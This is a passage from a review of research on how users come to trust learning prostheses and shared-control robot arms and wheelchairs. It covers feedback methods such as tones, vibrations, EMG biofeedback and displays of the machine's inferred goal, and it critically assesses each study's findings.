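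Both habits depended on the player knowing that the software was learning, roughly how it measured time, and how the gap between cue and wind was likely to change. A newcomer might think a late vibration meant the device was broken. Brenneis and colleagues think the checksum habit is probably limited to people who know this kind of software well.

The player's notes also show that he relied on the cues before he had good reason to. Counting was tiring, and he wrote that he was too eager to leave it to the software. In some trials he realised, with some panic, that he had forgotten to count, but the cue came and he got out in time. The larger report on the project, by Pilarski and colleagues in 2022, describes one trial with random timing and the fine version. The first useful cue came before the fourth gust, but the software then failed to give a reliable cue for five of the next six, and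 the wind caught him several times. By the eleventh gust he was counting for himself again and leaving much too early.

### Fast learning or longer notice

Brenneis and colleagues suggest that, if later studies confirm that people trust the coarse version more, fast learning matters more than accuracy for developing trust. They did not measure trust directly. The player wrote his notes after each session rather than after each trial, so nobody can tell which version a particular remark was about. Trust was the main theme of the notes, but several of the questions he was answering were about trust or confidence.

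The player nearly always waited for the cue with the coarse version, but often left before it with the fine version. This difference may not reflect greater trust in the coarse version, because whether he appears to wait also depends on when the cue comes. A player who ignores the cues and always leaves two seconds before the gust would appear to wait for a cue that comes three seconds before it, and to distrust one that comes one second before it. Pilarski and colleagues report that the player's departure times relative to the gust differed little between the versions compared with how much they varied from gust to gust, so most of the difference in waiting must have come from the timing of the cues.

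The same problem affects the racing. The player banked a point between the cue and the wind 14 times, 13 of them with the coarse version. But the coarse version regularly gave him more notice than he needed to escape, while the fine version left him little time to race. Brenneis and colleagues acknowledge this. They also argue that trust let him be bold or cautious as the situation required, but if both count as signs of trust, it is hard to see what behaviour would indicate a lack of trust.

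The player also had little chance to appreciate the fine version's accuracy. Its short slots traced the predicted wind more exactly, but he felt only a vibration that was on or off. The researchers had chosen the threshold so that both versions would eventually give about the same notice, and they point out that a lower threshold would probably have made the fine version useful sooner. His behaviour is therefore better evidence that people prefer timely cues than that they care how quickly the software learns.

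The short trials also favoured the fast learner. The fine version needed more than two of its five minutes to start giving reliable warnings, and the researchers then erased what it had learned. In the game without people, the receiving program had thousands of rounds to practise, and the fine version led to higher scores with fixed timing and equal scores otherwise. Two minutes of poor warnings would hardly matter on a prosthesis that someone wears for years, unless they left the wearer with a lasting distrust of it.

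Brenneis and colleagues propose comparing each learner with a version trained beforehand, and giving the player an optional second task that demands attention. A player who trusts the cues could work on the second task and leave the timing to the software. The researchers could also set a separate threshold for each version, so that the player got equal advance notice with each from the first useful cue onward.

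### When the player has to teach the software

In Frost Hollow, the software learned about the wind regardless of what the player did, but in the 2019 fruit-collecting game by Pilarski and colleagues, the player had to teach it. The player collected a fruit by touching it with the right hand. Touching it with the left hand taught the software what a fruit of that colour was worth, but used up the fruit without scoring. The relation between colour and value was new in every three-minute trial, so the player had to work it out and then use up fruit to teach it. The software's first predictions therefore depended on teaching from a player who was still learning the values.

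The player also had to learn what each fruit's sound meant. He made mistakes especially during the dark periods of about 20 seconds and with fruit in less familiar positions. Pilarski and colleagues still preferred the learned rule for playing sounds to the fixed one. They point to the score with all losses left out as a hint of what the pair might achieve once both had learned. But that score hides the harm done by bad cues, since a player who grabbed twice as much fruit at random would also roughly double it.

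A learned rule could in principle keep a new device quiet until its predictions are good enough to help, but it adds a second source of early mistakes. The rule has to learn too, and it can do so only by playing some sounds and seeing what happens.

### Whether first impressions last

Research on machines that only give advice suggests that early errors can do lasting damage to trust. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments on how people use a predictive algorithm after it makes a substantial error. When the error came soon after people started using the algorithm, they relied on it much less and continued to do so. When it came after long use, the drop was smaller and temporary. A device that starts with no knowledge of its task makes most of its errors early, when they would reduce people's reliance on it most.

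The timing of the error no longer had a significant effect when people had more control over how they used the predictions. This might help explain why people in Parker's cup task forgave the warnings they missed at first, since they could ignore a warning sound and rely on their eyes. A user has less freedom when an arm changes joints by itself. It may therefore make sense for a new arm to signal its predictions at first and act on them only after the user has seen them come true.

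Trust doesn't always rise when a machine gets better. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people worked with automation whose reliability either rose or fell, and they immediately saw how well they had done with its help. Their performance followed the automation's reliability, but their trust declined in both groups and depended on how reliable the automation had been at the start. The call-centre experiment by Berger and colleagues had a more positive result, perhaps because it showed the adviser's own estimates beside the correct answers, whereas a joint score doesn't show whether the person or the machine has improved.

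*How Can I Trust You?* reviews other automation studies, which have conflicting findings on whether early or late failures harm trust more. Differences in method may explain this. One study that found late failures more harmful gave people a questionnaire after the interaction, when they may have remembered the latest failure best.

People's opinion of a device can also recover after a first failure, even while the errors continue. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites work by Nesset and colleagues in which the first failure reduced trust more than later ones did. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people rated a robot that helps with bathing as less reliable, competent and understandable when it began to make errors, but their ratings then returned almost to the original level although the errors went on. This robot had worked properly at first, so people had a good impression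 to return to, whereas a device that starts from nothing has no initial period of working properly.

Designers can avoid some of these problems by giving the device an informed estimate to start from. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) compared three robots: one that learned its partner's preferences and adapted to them, one that learned without adapting, and one that did not learn. People trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than the other two when learning began without useful information, but trust did not differ significantly when it began with an informed estimate. Adapting seems to increase trust mainly when the robot would otherwise keep behaving badly. On a prosthesis, the starting estimate could come from a short training session, like the five minutes of deliberate collisions before the wall task.

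### People who did not build the machine

No Frost Hollow experiment with untrained players seems to have appeared since 2022. Parker and colleagues defend their own one-person study of contact warnings by arguing that a device is supposed to adapt to each individual, so its failure with even one person is informative. This is a good reason to take failures seriously, but it gives less support to a claim about what makes people in general trust a device.

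In a larger study, *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023), 60 students each taught a robot to recognise 25 household items over several weeks, in five sessions usually several days apart. The students named the objects on a tablet, then asked the robot to point to them. For each student, the robot used one of three learning methods. The first learned only from the latest session and tended to lose what it had learned before. The second protected older knowledge by storing a separate summary of each kind of object. The third kept all the images and retrained on them every time.

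With the forgetful method, the robot's accuracy fell from about 50% in the first session to about 25% in the last, and average trust fell from 2.52 to 1.51 on a five-point scale. With separate summaries, accuracy stayed near 50%, and trust was significantly below its starting level in only one session. With full retraining, accuracy fell from about 60% to 45%, but trust did not change significantly.

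The decline in trust within the forgetful group is better evidence than the differences between groups, because the groups differed before the robot had anything to forget. In the first session, the forgetful and separate-summary methods were about equally accurate, but average trust was 2.52 in one group and 3.07 in the other. The decline suggests that unlearning is a problem for trust as well as for performance. If a prosthesis stops warning its user about a wall because the user has been avoiding it, the user may feel that the arm has lost a skill.

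Trust did not grow with either of the better methods, although the robot knew more objects each time. An earlier study found that people's trust grew as they taught a robot, but that robot was simulated and followed a script. Ayub's robot learned from real and often imperfect teaching, and its accuracy never rose. The study therefore shows how untrained people respond to a robot that stays mediocre or gets worse, but not how they would respond to one that became good.

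Ayub and colleagues suggest telling users how many times they have taught the robot an object and how many examples the robot needs to perform acceptably. This would show how far the learning has progressed rather than a particular prediction. A prosthetic arm could similarly signal that it has encountered a movement only once or twice, so that its user would know not to judge it yet.

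## Showing users the controller's own output

Before a myoelectric arm can predict its user's next move, its software has to estimate the user's current command from muscle signals. The command might be to close the hand at half speed. Users normally learn what the software has estimated only by watching the hand move. A designer could instead let them see, hear or feel the estimate while the hand is moving, or even before it moves.

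The controller's output is an estimate of the user's present intent, not a forecast. A tone that means "close the hand" sounds the same whether the user is reaching for a cup or has just put one down. But several experiments with such displays have an advantage over most experiments on learned predictions, because the controller stayed the same and only the user's information changed.

### Decisions and continuous estimates

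The software's estimate can come from a classifier, which chooses one movement from a list, or a regressor, which gives a continuous value for each direction of movement. Suppose someone wants to close the hand, and the muscle signals produce a value of 0.6 for closing and 0.4 for moving the thumb sideways. A regressor makes both movements at once, so the thumb drifts, while a classifier chooses "close" and moves only the fingers.

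Dropping the weaker signal makes the hand steadier, but it also removes information that the user could learn from. If the next contraction gives 0.49 for closing and 0.51 for the thumb, the thumb moves, even though the user had no sign that the previous attempt nearly failed. Improvement is just as hard to notice, because someone who reduces the stray thumb signal from 0.4 to 0.1 sees the fingers close as before.

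When people see a regressor's output, they can continuously adjust the strength of a contraction, but with a classifier they can only notice that a label is wrong and try a different contraction (Tam, Boukadoum and colleagues, 2021, *Intuitive real-time control strategy for high-density myoelectric hand prosthesis*). The paper cites an experiment by Hahne and colleagues in which people adapted to changes in their muscle signals, with clearer results for regression than for classification.

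A designer could also display a classifier's confidence, such as 0.95 for "close" when the decision is firm or 0.51 when it is narrow. None of the experiments described below displayed such a number. The nearest equivalent is a pair of tones whose loudness follows a regressor's two values. A user who hears both equally loudly knows that the decision could go either way.

### Measuring the user's internal model

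Ahmed Shehata and colleagues at the University of New Brunswick developed tests of how well people understand a controller, to supplement the usual performance measures. One test measures the *adaptation rate*, which is how much of an error a person corrects on the next attempt.

In *Improving internal model strength and performance of prosthetic hands using augmented feedback* (Shehata, Engels and colleagues, 2018), people closed a robot hand on an object. The ideal command was pure closing, with no sideways movement of the thumb. On a graph with closing on one axis and thumb movement on the other, the error is the angle between the ideal command and the actual one. The researchers fitted this equation to 40 attempts:

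next error − current error = −a × (current error) + b

Here a is the adaptation rate and b is a constant. Suppose b is zero and the current error is 20 degrees. With an adaptation rate of 0.75, the next error is 5 degrees. With a rate of 1, it is zero. With a rate of 1.2, the person overcorrects and ends up 4 degrees off in the other direction.

The researchers used only the start of each movement, so that the error would reflect the person's plan and not a correction made along the way. A rate near 1 doesn't prove that the person has learned, because errors that vary at random around a fixed average also produce one. After a large error, the next is usually smaller by chance. A low rate is more informative, because it means that errors persist from one attempt to the next.

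The other test measures the *just-noticeable difference*, the smallest change in the controller that a person can detect. The person makes two attempts, and in one the software secretly rotates the command on the same graph. A 90-degree rotation would turn a thumb command into a closing command. The person then says which attempt felt different. The researchers adjust the rotation until the person can detect it about 84% of the time.

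A controller that drops the weaker signal makes this test harder. If the software rotates a pure closing command by 30 degrees, closing is still the larger part, so the hand closes, but a little more slowly. Once the rotation exceeds 45 degrees, the thumb moves instead. A user who perceives both signals could notice the change much earlier.

The researchers calculate the uncertainty of the internal model from the results of both tests and the variability of the person's commands. Lower uncertainty means a stronger model.

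### Hearing the signal that the controller drops

*Audible Feedback Improves Internal Model Strength and Performance of Myoelectric Prosthesis Control* (Shehata, Scheme and Sensinger, 2018) applied these tests to 24 able-bodied people who moved a cursor by tensing their forearm muscles. Eight people used raw control, in which the cursor followed both of the regressor's signals at once. Eight used filtered control, in which it followed only the stronger signal, much as it would under a classifier. The last eight used the same filtered control with sound added. Each of the four directions had its own tone, which grew louder as the regressor's value for that direction rose, so people could hear the signal that the filter dropped.

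| Average result | Raw | Filtered | Filtered with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation rate | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Just-noticeable difference | 45° | 59° | 47° |
| Internal-model uncertainty | 0.055 | 0.14 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy, targets in one direction | 65% | 73% | 80% |

Plain filtered control was significantly worse than the other two conditions on all three measures of the internal model, and those two did not differ significantly from each other. The sound therefore seems to have made up for most of what people lost through the filter. The group that heard the sound also took more direct paths than either of the other groups to targets straight up, down, left or right. They were more accurate too, but significantly so only compared with raw control.

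The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or directness of path on diagonal targets, which required both directions. This is disappointing, because the sound carried information about that combination of signals. The researchers suggest that larger groups might reveal a difference.

The experiment with the robot hand tested whether the benefit would extend to a real device. Fourteen able-bodied people carried an object over a barrier, and the object signalled that it had "broken" if they gripped it with more than about 3.1 newtons. Seven people did the tests first without sound and then with it, while the other seven did them without sound both times.

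With the tones, successful transfers rose from 37% to 65%, and the just-noticeable difference fell from 58.5 to 44.6 degrees. Successful transfers took about the same time, 8.3 seconds with the tones and 8.4 without. Participants always did the tests with tones second, so practice could have contributed to the improvement. The group that repeated the tests without tones did not improve significantly, which is some evidence against a practice effect, but seven people are too few to rule out a modest one.

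Shehata and colleagues define an adaptation rate of 1 as perfect. The rate rose from 0.75 without the tones to 1.2 with them, which they count as an improvement, but 1.2 is hardly closer to 1. People without the tones left a quarter of each error uncorrected, and people with the tones overcorrected by a fifth. The smaller just-noticeable difference is better evidence, though people heard the tones during that test too. It shows that the tones made a change in the controller easier to detect, but it doesn't show that people would still have detected the change without them.

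### Better grasping without a better score

Some participants found the continuous tones distracting, so *When Less Is More* (Engels, Shehata and colleagues, 2019) tested short vibrations (60 milliseconds) on the forearm when the hand touched, lifted, put down or released the object. The study added 14 new people to the 14 from the previous experiment, making four groups of seven.

| Feedback added to sight | Just-noticeable difference | Internal-model uncertainty | Successful transfers |
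|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67° | 2.14 | significantly fewer than the rest |
| Tones | 44.6° | 0.22 | 65% |
| Vibrations | 78.6° | 1.4 | 55% |
| Both | 70.6° | 2.0 | 70% |

All three kinds of added feedback helped people carry the object without breaking it, but internal-model scores improved only when people received tones without vibrations. With both, their scores were no better than with sight alone. Grip-force recordings suggest that they used the tones in early attempts and relied more on the vibrations later.

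A person can evidently get better at grasping without scoring better on understanding the controller. People who received vibrations closed the hand in a smooth, practised way, which normally indicates a good internal model. Engels and colleagues suspect that their tests miss part of what people learn, especially about touch. The tests concern the relation between muscle signals and movement, and a vibration on contact reveals little about it.

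The scores are also a poor substitute for measuring trust. Engels and colleagues say that one component, sensory uncertainty, determines people's trust in the information they receive. They calculate it by halving the square of the just-noticeable difference and subtracting the variability of the person's commands. The result estimates how precisely someone can perceive the controller's behaviour, not whether they would use the hand to carry a full glass. The researchers didn't ask participants in any of the three experiments whether they trusted the hand.

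### Muscle signals as a forecast of grip force

An estimate of present intent can act as a forecast if the machine always responds to it in the same way. Under proportional control, a user who keeps the muscle signal at half its range as the hand closes will grip with about half the maximum force on contact. The machine doesn't have to learn this prediction because it follows from how the controller works, but it holds only if the user keeps the contraction steady.

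*EMG Biofeedback for online predictive control of grasping force* (Dosen, Markovic and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people could use this relation. EMG biofeedback shows people the level of their own muscle signals. This information is available as soon as the hand starts to close, whereas force feedback begins only at contact.

Ten able-bodied people and two experienced prosthesis users controlled a real hand in another room. On a screen, they saw a simple gripper that copied the hand's movements, a line for the target force and a bar for the actual force. In one condition, they also saw a bar for their muscle signal. With this bar, the average error fell from 10% to 5% of the hand's maximum force for the able-bodied people, and from 11% to 6% for the prosthesis users.

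Grips were also more consistent with the muscle bar. Without it, the middle half of the able-bodied people's grips spanned 10% of the maximum force at the lowest target and 16% at the highest. With the bar, the span was 6 or 7% at every target.

The benefit was smaller when people had to keep changing their grip to follow a moving target for 110 seconds. The average error fell from 15.5% to 13.5%, and the number of sudden losses of force fell from ten to seven. The hand limited what people could do because its force changed in jumps.

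The target line also made the routine grasping task easier than everyday use in one respect. Participants could line up the muscle bar with it before the hand touched anything, whereas a person picking up a grape has no line showing the right force.

### When people can see the object give way

Mamidanna, Dideriksen and Dosen (2021), in *The impact of objective functions on control policies in closed-loop control*, note that some studies found no benefit from added feedback, especially when people could see and hear the prosthesis. Showing muscle signals might avoid this problem, because people can't otherwise see the command the controller has computed.

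Tchimino, Dideriksen and Dosen (2023) tested this idea in *EMG feedback improves grasping of compliant objects using a myoelectric prosthesis*. They asked ten able-bodied people to open clothespins with a prosthetic hand, squeezing each pin until its handles just touched, and no harder. Participants could watch the handles throughout. In one condition, vibrators around the upper arm also indicated the level of their muscle signal.

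With the vibrations, success rose from 72.2% to 87.6%, but people were no faster. With the softest pin, they were slightly slower, taking 3.3 seconds instead of 2.8. The researchers had expected people to succeed equally often in both conditions but to work faster with the vibrations.

People usually gripped a pin lightly, paused and then squeezed harder. During the pause, the hand didn't move until the muscle signal exceeded the level that matched its current grip, so there was no movement to watch. The vibrations showed how close the signal was to that level. People seem to have used both sight and the vibrations carefully instead of relying on the vibrations to save time.

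Some signals are therefore useful even when the user can see the task. Unlike the load warnings in Parker's cup task, a display of the muscle signal adds information about what causes the next movement. However, the clothespin participants had learned which vibration level suited each colour of pin, and a user handling an unfamiliar object would have to guess the right level.

### The same display at three speeds

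Mamidanna, Dideriksen and Dosen (2022), in *Estimating speed-accuracy trade-offs to evaluate and understand closed-loop prosthesis interfaces*, compared muscle-signal feedback with force feedback. Ten able-bodied people used both, a week apart, with half starting on each. The same five vibrators indicated six levels of muscle signal in one session and six levels of grip force in the other. Participants had to pick up a block with a specified force within a specified time. In each session, they made 90 training attempts before the 90 that counted.

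| Time allowed | Success with muscle-signal feedback | Success with force feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 seconds | 75.8% | 71.1% |
| 2–4 seconds | 86.3% | 74.6% |
| 4–8 seconds | 89.2% | 88.0% |

The difference was significant only at the middle speed. In the fastest condition, people probably had too little time to use the muscle-signal feedback, and training with only two target forces may have taught them what to do without it. In the slowest condition, they could grip gently and increase the force in steps with either type of feedback. One participant with an amputation also did better with muscle-signal feedback at the middle speed, succeeding in 76.6% of attempts, compared with 53.3% with force feedback.

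An experiment run only at the fastest or slowest speed would have found no significant difference. Some null results in this field may therefore depend on the pace of the task.

Muscle-signal feedback may be especially useful when the controller changes. In *EMG feedback outperforms force feedback in the presence of prosthesis control disturbance* (Tchimino, Dideriksen and Dosen, 2022), 20 able-bodied people and one person with an amputation used a prosthesis while the researchers made it more or less sensitive to muscle signals without telling them. People coped better with muscle-signal feedback than with force feedback. Someone who feels an unusually strong vibration during a familiar contraction can relax before the hand reaches the object, whereas with force feedback they would notice the problem only after contact. A learning controller that changed its response could similarly confuse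 its user, although the changes in this experiment were artificial and temporary.

### Choosing between sound and vibration

Prosthesis users need a way to receive the information that a laboratory display shows on a screen. Blanco‐Diaz, Dosen and Cappello (2026), in *Osseoperceptive EMG Feedback Improves Grasp Force Control in Myoelectric Prosthetic Hands*, used a single 20-gram device on the elbow that sends vibrations through the bone. The user feels the vibrations, hears them or both, depending on their frequency and strength.

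Thirteen able-bodied people tried to grip with one of five forces. They chose the right force in 50% of attempts without feedback and 71% with sound. They succeeded in 60% with either vibration alone or both sound and vibration, which was not significantly better than no feedback. As in the experiment by Engels and colleagues, combining two types of feedback gave no extra benefit. But the one participant with an amputation did best with vibration alone, so designers may need to let users choose the type of feedback.

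*Using EMG Biofeedback to Restore Closed-Loop Neural Control* (Driscoll, Tacca and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a powered ankle. Participants wore a vest full of vibration motors. Tensing the shin muscle moved the vibration up the chest, and tensing the calf muscle moved it up the back. Six people with a below-knee amputation and six without one had to move the ankle to target positions without seeing it. The vest improved their accuracy, but its effect varied widely among the people with amputations and was clearest when they had to raise the toes.

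Participants had to pass a practice stage by reaching at least 70% of the targets in a trial, so the results apply to people who could already control the ankle fairly well. Participants were also sitting down, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could attend to the vest while walking.

### What remains when the display is off

A classifier that nobody retrains usually becomes less accurate over time. *Deep Learning for Electromyographic Hand Gesture Signal Classification Using Transfer Learning* (2018) includes a small study of whether users can compensate. Eight able-bodied people used the same classifier for 14 days without recalibrating it. Only one group saw the name of the gesture that the classifier had recognised. Accuracy declined in the other group, while people who saw the name seemed able to prevent the decline.

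Seeing a controller's decisions can help people adapt to it, even without the continuous values behind them. But someone who sees the wrong gesture name can correct the contraction immediately, which raises accuracy without necessarily building a lasting skill.

Shehata and colleagues have some evidence that the benefit lasts at least briefly. Four people in the cursor experiment used filtered control first with the tones and then without them, and their accuracy for targets in one direction rose from 84% to 94%. The extra practice could explain this. The researchers also ran 28 such comparisons on groups of four, so one or two would probably have been significant by chance.

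Stuttaford (2023), in *Training, Retaining and Transferring Novel Myoelectric Skills for Prosthetic Hand Control*, warns that a live display may teach people to depend on information they won't have in daily life. His experiments compared live and delayed feedback on muscle control, during four days of laboratory training with a follow-up 18 days later, and during five days of training at home. People who trained with delayed feedback retained more of their skill when the feedback was gone. In a further study, this kind of training improved control of an actual prosthesis.

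The order of practice may matter too. In the 2021 force-feedback experiment by Mamidanna and colleagues, people who first learned to grip slowly and accurately could later speed up, but those who had trained under time pressure could not become more accurate when the researchers removed the time limit.

A display used only for training has to leave users with a skill that lasts without it, unlike a display built permanently into the prosthesis. Shehata and colleagues suggest that users could turn the sound on occasionally to refresh their understanding. If the controller keeps learning, users might also need the sound after an update.

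## Showing what a wheelchair or robot arm thinks the user wants

Muscle signals can make a prosthetic hand close, but they don't identify the object its user wants to pick up. Some assistive robot arms guess the object from how the user moves a joystick, then help steer toward it. When the guess is wrong, the help pulls the arm away from where the user wants to go. Designers have tried showing users the guessed goal, the machine's planned path, and how much the machine contributes to the movement. In some of their experiments, the software made its guesses the same way whether or not the user could see them.

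### Guessing the goal and blending the commands

The software starts with a list of possible goals and gives each one a probability. Whenever the user moves the joystick, it updates these probabilities:

new probability ∝ old probability × chance of this movement from someone with that goal

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the software rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To work out the chances, the software needs a model of how people steer. In a common model, people usually move toward their goal but sometimes make less useful movements.

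Suppose two cups stand on a table, one 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead and the other 30 degrees to the right. The user wants the right cup, and the software starts by assigning each cup a probability of 50%. The user's first push accidentally veers slightly left. The software's model gives such a push a probability of 0.35 if the user wants the left cup and 0.15 if the user wants the right one. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.175 and 0.075, which rescale to 70% for the left cup and 30% for the right.

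The software now calculates a command toward the left-hand cup and blends it with the user's:

movement = (1 − α) × user's command + α × machine's command

Here α is the machine's share of the control, not a learning rate. Many systems raise it as the software's confidence rises. Suppose α is 0.4 and the user pushes directly toward the right-hand cup at 10 centimetres per second, which is 8.7 forward and 5 to the right. The machine's command is also 8.7 forward, but 5 to the left. The gripper then moves forward at the full 8.7 centimetres per second, but to the right at only 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 centimetre per second. With α at 0.6, it would move left at 1 centimetre per second while the user pushed right.

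The joystick feels normal, so the user sees only that the arm hardly turns and could easily blame a weak motor or their own aim. If the guess had been right, both commands would have pointed the same way and the arm would have gone exactly where the user steered, so the hidden help could have been hard to notice.

Suppose the user wants the right-hand cup, but the software gives it a 30% probability and the left-hand cup 70%. A user who could see this would know to push right. If a firm push to the right is three times as likely from someone who wants the right-hand cup as from someone who wants the left, the right-hand cup's probability rises to 56%, and the machine starts to help. A push straight ahead is equally likely with either goal, so it leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the user lets go to see what happens, some systems carry on toward the wrong cup.

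### Hidden help was faster but felt less like control

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, tested two kinds of help without showing people what the software had inferred. The first was ordinary blending, which helped only once the software had inferred one goal with confidence. The second helped immediately, aiming at all the likely goals together. With two cups ahead, for example, the arm can start moving forward before the software has identified which one the user wants.

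Ten people with experience in robotics used both methods to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. Early help was significantly faster and needed less joystick movement, but people felt significantly more in control with late help. They tended to prefer late help, averaging 2.9 on a scale from 1 (late) to 7 (early), although this was not significantly different from neutral. One person who got faster with early help still complained of "feeling it has a mind of its own". Some people who preferred early help let the arm do most of the moving and steered only to correct it, while those who preferred late help often steered against it.

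In the second, harder task, 23 able-bodied people tried to spear one of three bites of food with a fork held by a robot arm. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so they had to switch between three modes, much as prosthesis users switch between joints. With early help, people succeeded more often, took less time and switched modes less than with the joystick alone. Late help did not save significant time. For 69% of the time, the software was not confident enough to help, and the hardest part, turning the fork to point down, came at the start. One participant said that "most of the hard work was done by me".

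People felt less in control with each increase in help, from the joystick alone to late help, early help and then full autonomy. They still ranked early help significantly above late help. Full autonomy was fastest, but it chose the bite itself, and people tended to rank it below the joystick alone. They seem to have accepted some loss of control on a hard task as long as they could still choose the goal.

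Of the eight people who missed a bite under full autonomy, five commented on the algorithm's failure. Of the 19 who missed at least one with the joystick alone, only two commented on their own performance, while others blamed things such as the joystick or their viewpoint. When people shared control with the software, they did not blame the system for the algorithm's mistakes. People may therefore sometimes think better of a machine when its errors are hidden, though this evidence comes from comments rather than answers to a question about blame.

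Javdani and colleagues thought that more practice or an explanation might have made people like early help better in the first task, but they didn't test this. Another experiment suggests that an explanation would not have fully solved the problem. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people guided a robot arm toward a single object. The software already knew the object's position, so it could not guess the wrong goal and had no hidden goal to reveal. People's sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling the movement, still fell as the machine's share of control rose.

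People also felt more agency on trials where the arm took a longer path (r = 0.52). Collier and colleagues suggest estimating part of this feeling from the angle between the user's command and the arm's movement. In the two-cup example with α at 0.4, that angle is about 23 degrees. The arm can move toward the cup the user wants but take a different path than the user intends, so marking the goal would leave part of the mismatch unexplained.

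### Marking the goal

In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) compared hiding a robot arm's guesses with revealing them, keeping the inference and blending rules the same. Twenty-five people used a joystick to make the arm put groceries on shelves and sort recycling from a cluttered table. They tried plain joystick control, assistance with the guesses hidden, and the same assistance with the guesses revealed in one of four ways. A tablet either outlined the most likely object or showed every candidate with its probability. A voice either named the most likely object or read out the probabilities above 40%. In the two-cup example, the voice reading out probabilities would mention only the left-hand cup.

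All four displays significantly increased how much of the time the software's guess matched the user's actual goal. The guess also changed less often. People who could see or hear the guess apparently steered differently, which gave the software better evidence. Belsare and colleagues call the changes of guess "corrective inputs", but they didn't count the user's pushes, so the result is only indirect evidence that people had to correct the arm less.

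The effect on trust was much weaker. In the recycling task, average trust rose from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale when the tablet outlined only the most likely object. No other display raised trust significantly in that task, and none did in the shelving task. Participants always knew which display they were using, which could have influenced their ratings. Only two of the 25 participants preferred to have the guesses hidden for shelving, and only one did for recycling.

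A display on a tablet helps only when the user looks at it. In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) tested displays with ten people who had to guide a robot arm while playing a game on a screen. The screen was in a different direction from the arm, so nobody could watch both at once. An augmented-reality headset, which overlays computer graphics on the wearer's view of the room, showed paths to the possible goals, with the likelier ones brighter. A wristband squeezed the user's wrist when the likely goals began to require different movements, then vibrated to suggest which way to guide the arm. With two cups ahead, the wristband would stay still at first, then prompt the user to push left or right when the arm had to turn.

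Compared with a graphical display on the game's screen, the headset and wristband together significantly reduced the time people spent guiding the arm, and people conveyed their goal more efficiently. The headset alone did not significantly reduce guiding time. The wristband also improved game scores, with or without the headset. Some participants found the headset uncomfortable, which may have worsened its results. Every condition gave people some information about the inference, so the experiment doesn't compare any of these displays with hiding it.

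### Showing the path

An outline around a cup shows the inferred goal but not how the arm will reach it. The arm may have to move away from the cup briefly because one of its joints can't turn any further, and the user may take this for a wrong guess. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, Brooks and Szafir (2020) tested whether showing the path would help. Wearing augmented-reality headsets, 27 people guided a robot arm to four objects. One group saw no information about the assistance, another saw a sphere around the inferred goal, and the third saw the sphere and a series of virtual grippers along the planned path.

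Participants started with plain joystick control and then used three levels of assistance, with α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99. Assistance began once the probability of one goal passed 50%. The table gives averages for the assisted grasps.

| Display | Part of the movement without user input | Predictability (1–5) | Usability (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.22 | 63 |
| Goal | 39% | 2.26 | 65 |
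| Goal and path | 58% | 3.15 | 77 |

Showing the goal and path together significantly increased both the predictability score and the share of the movement that people left to the machine, though the predictability score was still only just above the middle of the scale. Showing only the goal had no significant effect on either measure. Neither usability nor the number of failed grasps differed significantly between the groups.

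The goal sphere had a weak result in Brooks and Szafir's experiment, but naming or outlining the goal helped in the experiment by Belsare and colleagues. This may be because Belsare and colleagues measured whether the software had the right goal, while Brooks and Szafir measured whether people let go of the controls. Knowing the goal may be enough to correct a wrong guess but not enough to feel safe letting go. Brooks and Szafir also compared small groups, which can miss a moderate effect, whereas Belsare's participants tried every display and so served as their own comparison. Brooks and Szafir had no group that saw only the path, so the benefit they found may have come from showing the path and goal together.

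The arm's own movement can also reveal its goal. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) programmed an arm to avoid ambiguous paths. For each possible movement, the software divides the likelihood that someone heading for the guessed goal would make it by the likelihood for someone heading for the most easily confused alternative. The logarithm of this ratio measures how clear the movement is, and the software weighs it against progress toward the goal. Moving straight ahead between two cups scores zero because it is equally likely for either cup. If the guessed goal is the left-hand cup, a movement four times as likely for that cup scores about 1.4, so the arm tends to swing left early.

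They first tested this in a simulation with 20 people and two goals that lay in almost the same direction. Halfway through each trial, they paused and asked the participant which goal the software had inferred. Participants answered correctly in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, hardly better than guessing, and in 96% with moderately exaggerated movement. Stronger exaggeration raised this to 99%, but some participants found the movement too assertive.

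Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. With the clearer movements, they used 27% less joystick input and rated the arm more intuitive, with an average of 8.25 out of 10 instead of 5.08. But reaching the box took 12% longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. Unlike a tablet display, this method changes how the arm helps, so the results could come from people understanding the arm better, from its different path, or from both.

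Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction. The arm would then swing decisively toward the wrong cup. The user might notice the error sooner but have to move the arm back further.

### Displays for wheelchair drivers

A wheelchair can share control with its driver without guessing the destination. The chair in *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance* (Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris, 2018) projects the driver's joystick command forward and checks whether it leads to a collision. If the way is clear, the command goes straight to the motors. Otherwise, the software chooses a command that balances distance from obstacles with the driver's intended direction and speed. To a driver who doesn't know this, the chair may seem to turn away from a doorway for no reason.

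The researchers added an augmented-reality headset that showed the chair's predicted path for the next two seconds as a grey strip on the floor. Green circles marked where the path met an obstacle. Two arrows floated ahead of the driver, a green one for the joystick command and a red one for the command the chair carried out. The headset also showed the view from a camera behind the seat, with the path and obstacle markers drawn over it.

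Sixteen able-bodied people drove four times around a course that included a doorway and a narrow passage. One group saw the graphics during the first three rounds, and the other wore the headset with nothing displayed. The group without the graphics was faster on average in every round, including the last, when neither group saw them. The graphics may have interfered with learning, or the faster group may have had better drivers.

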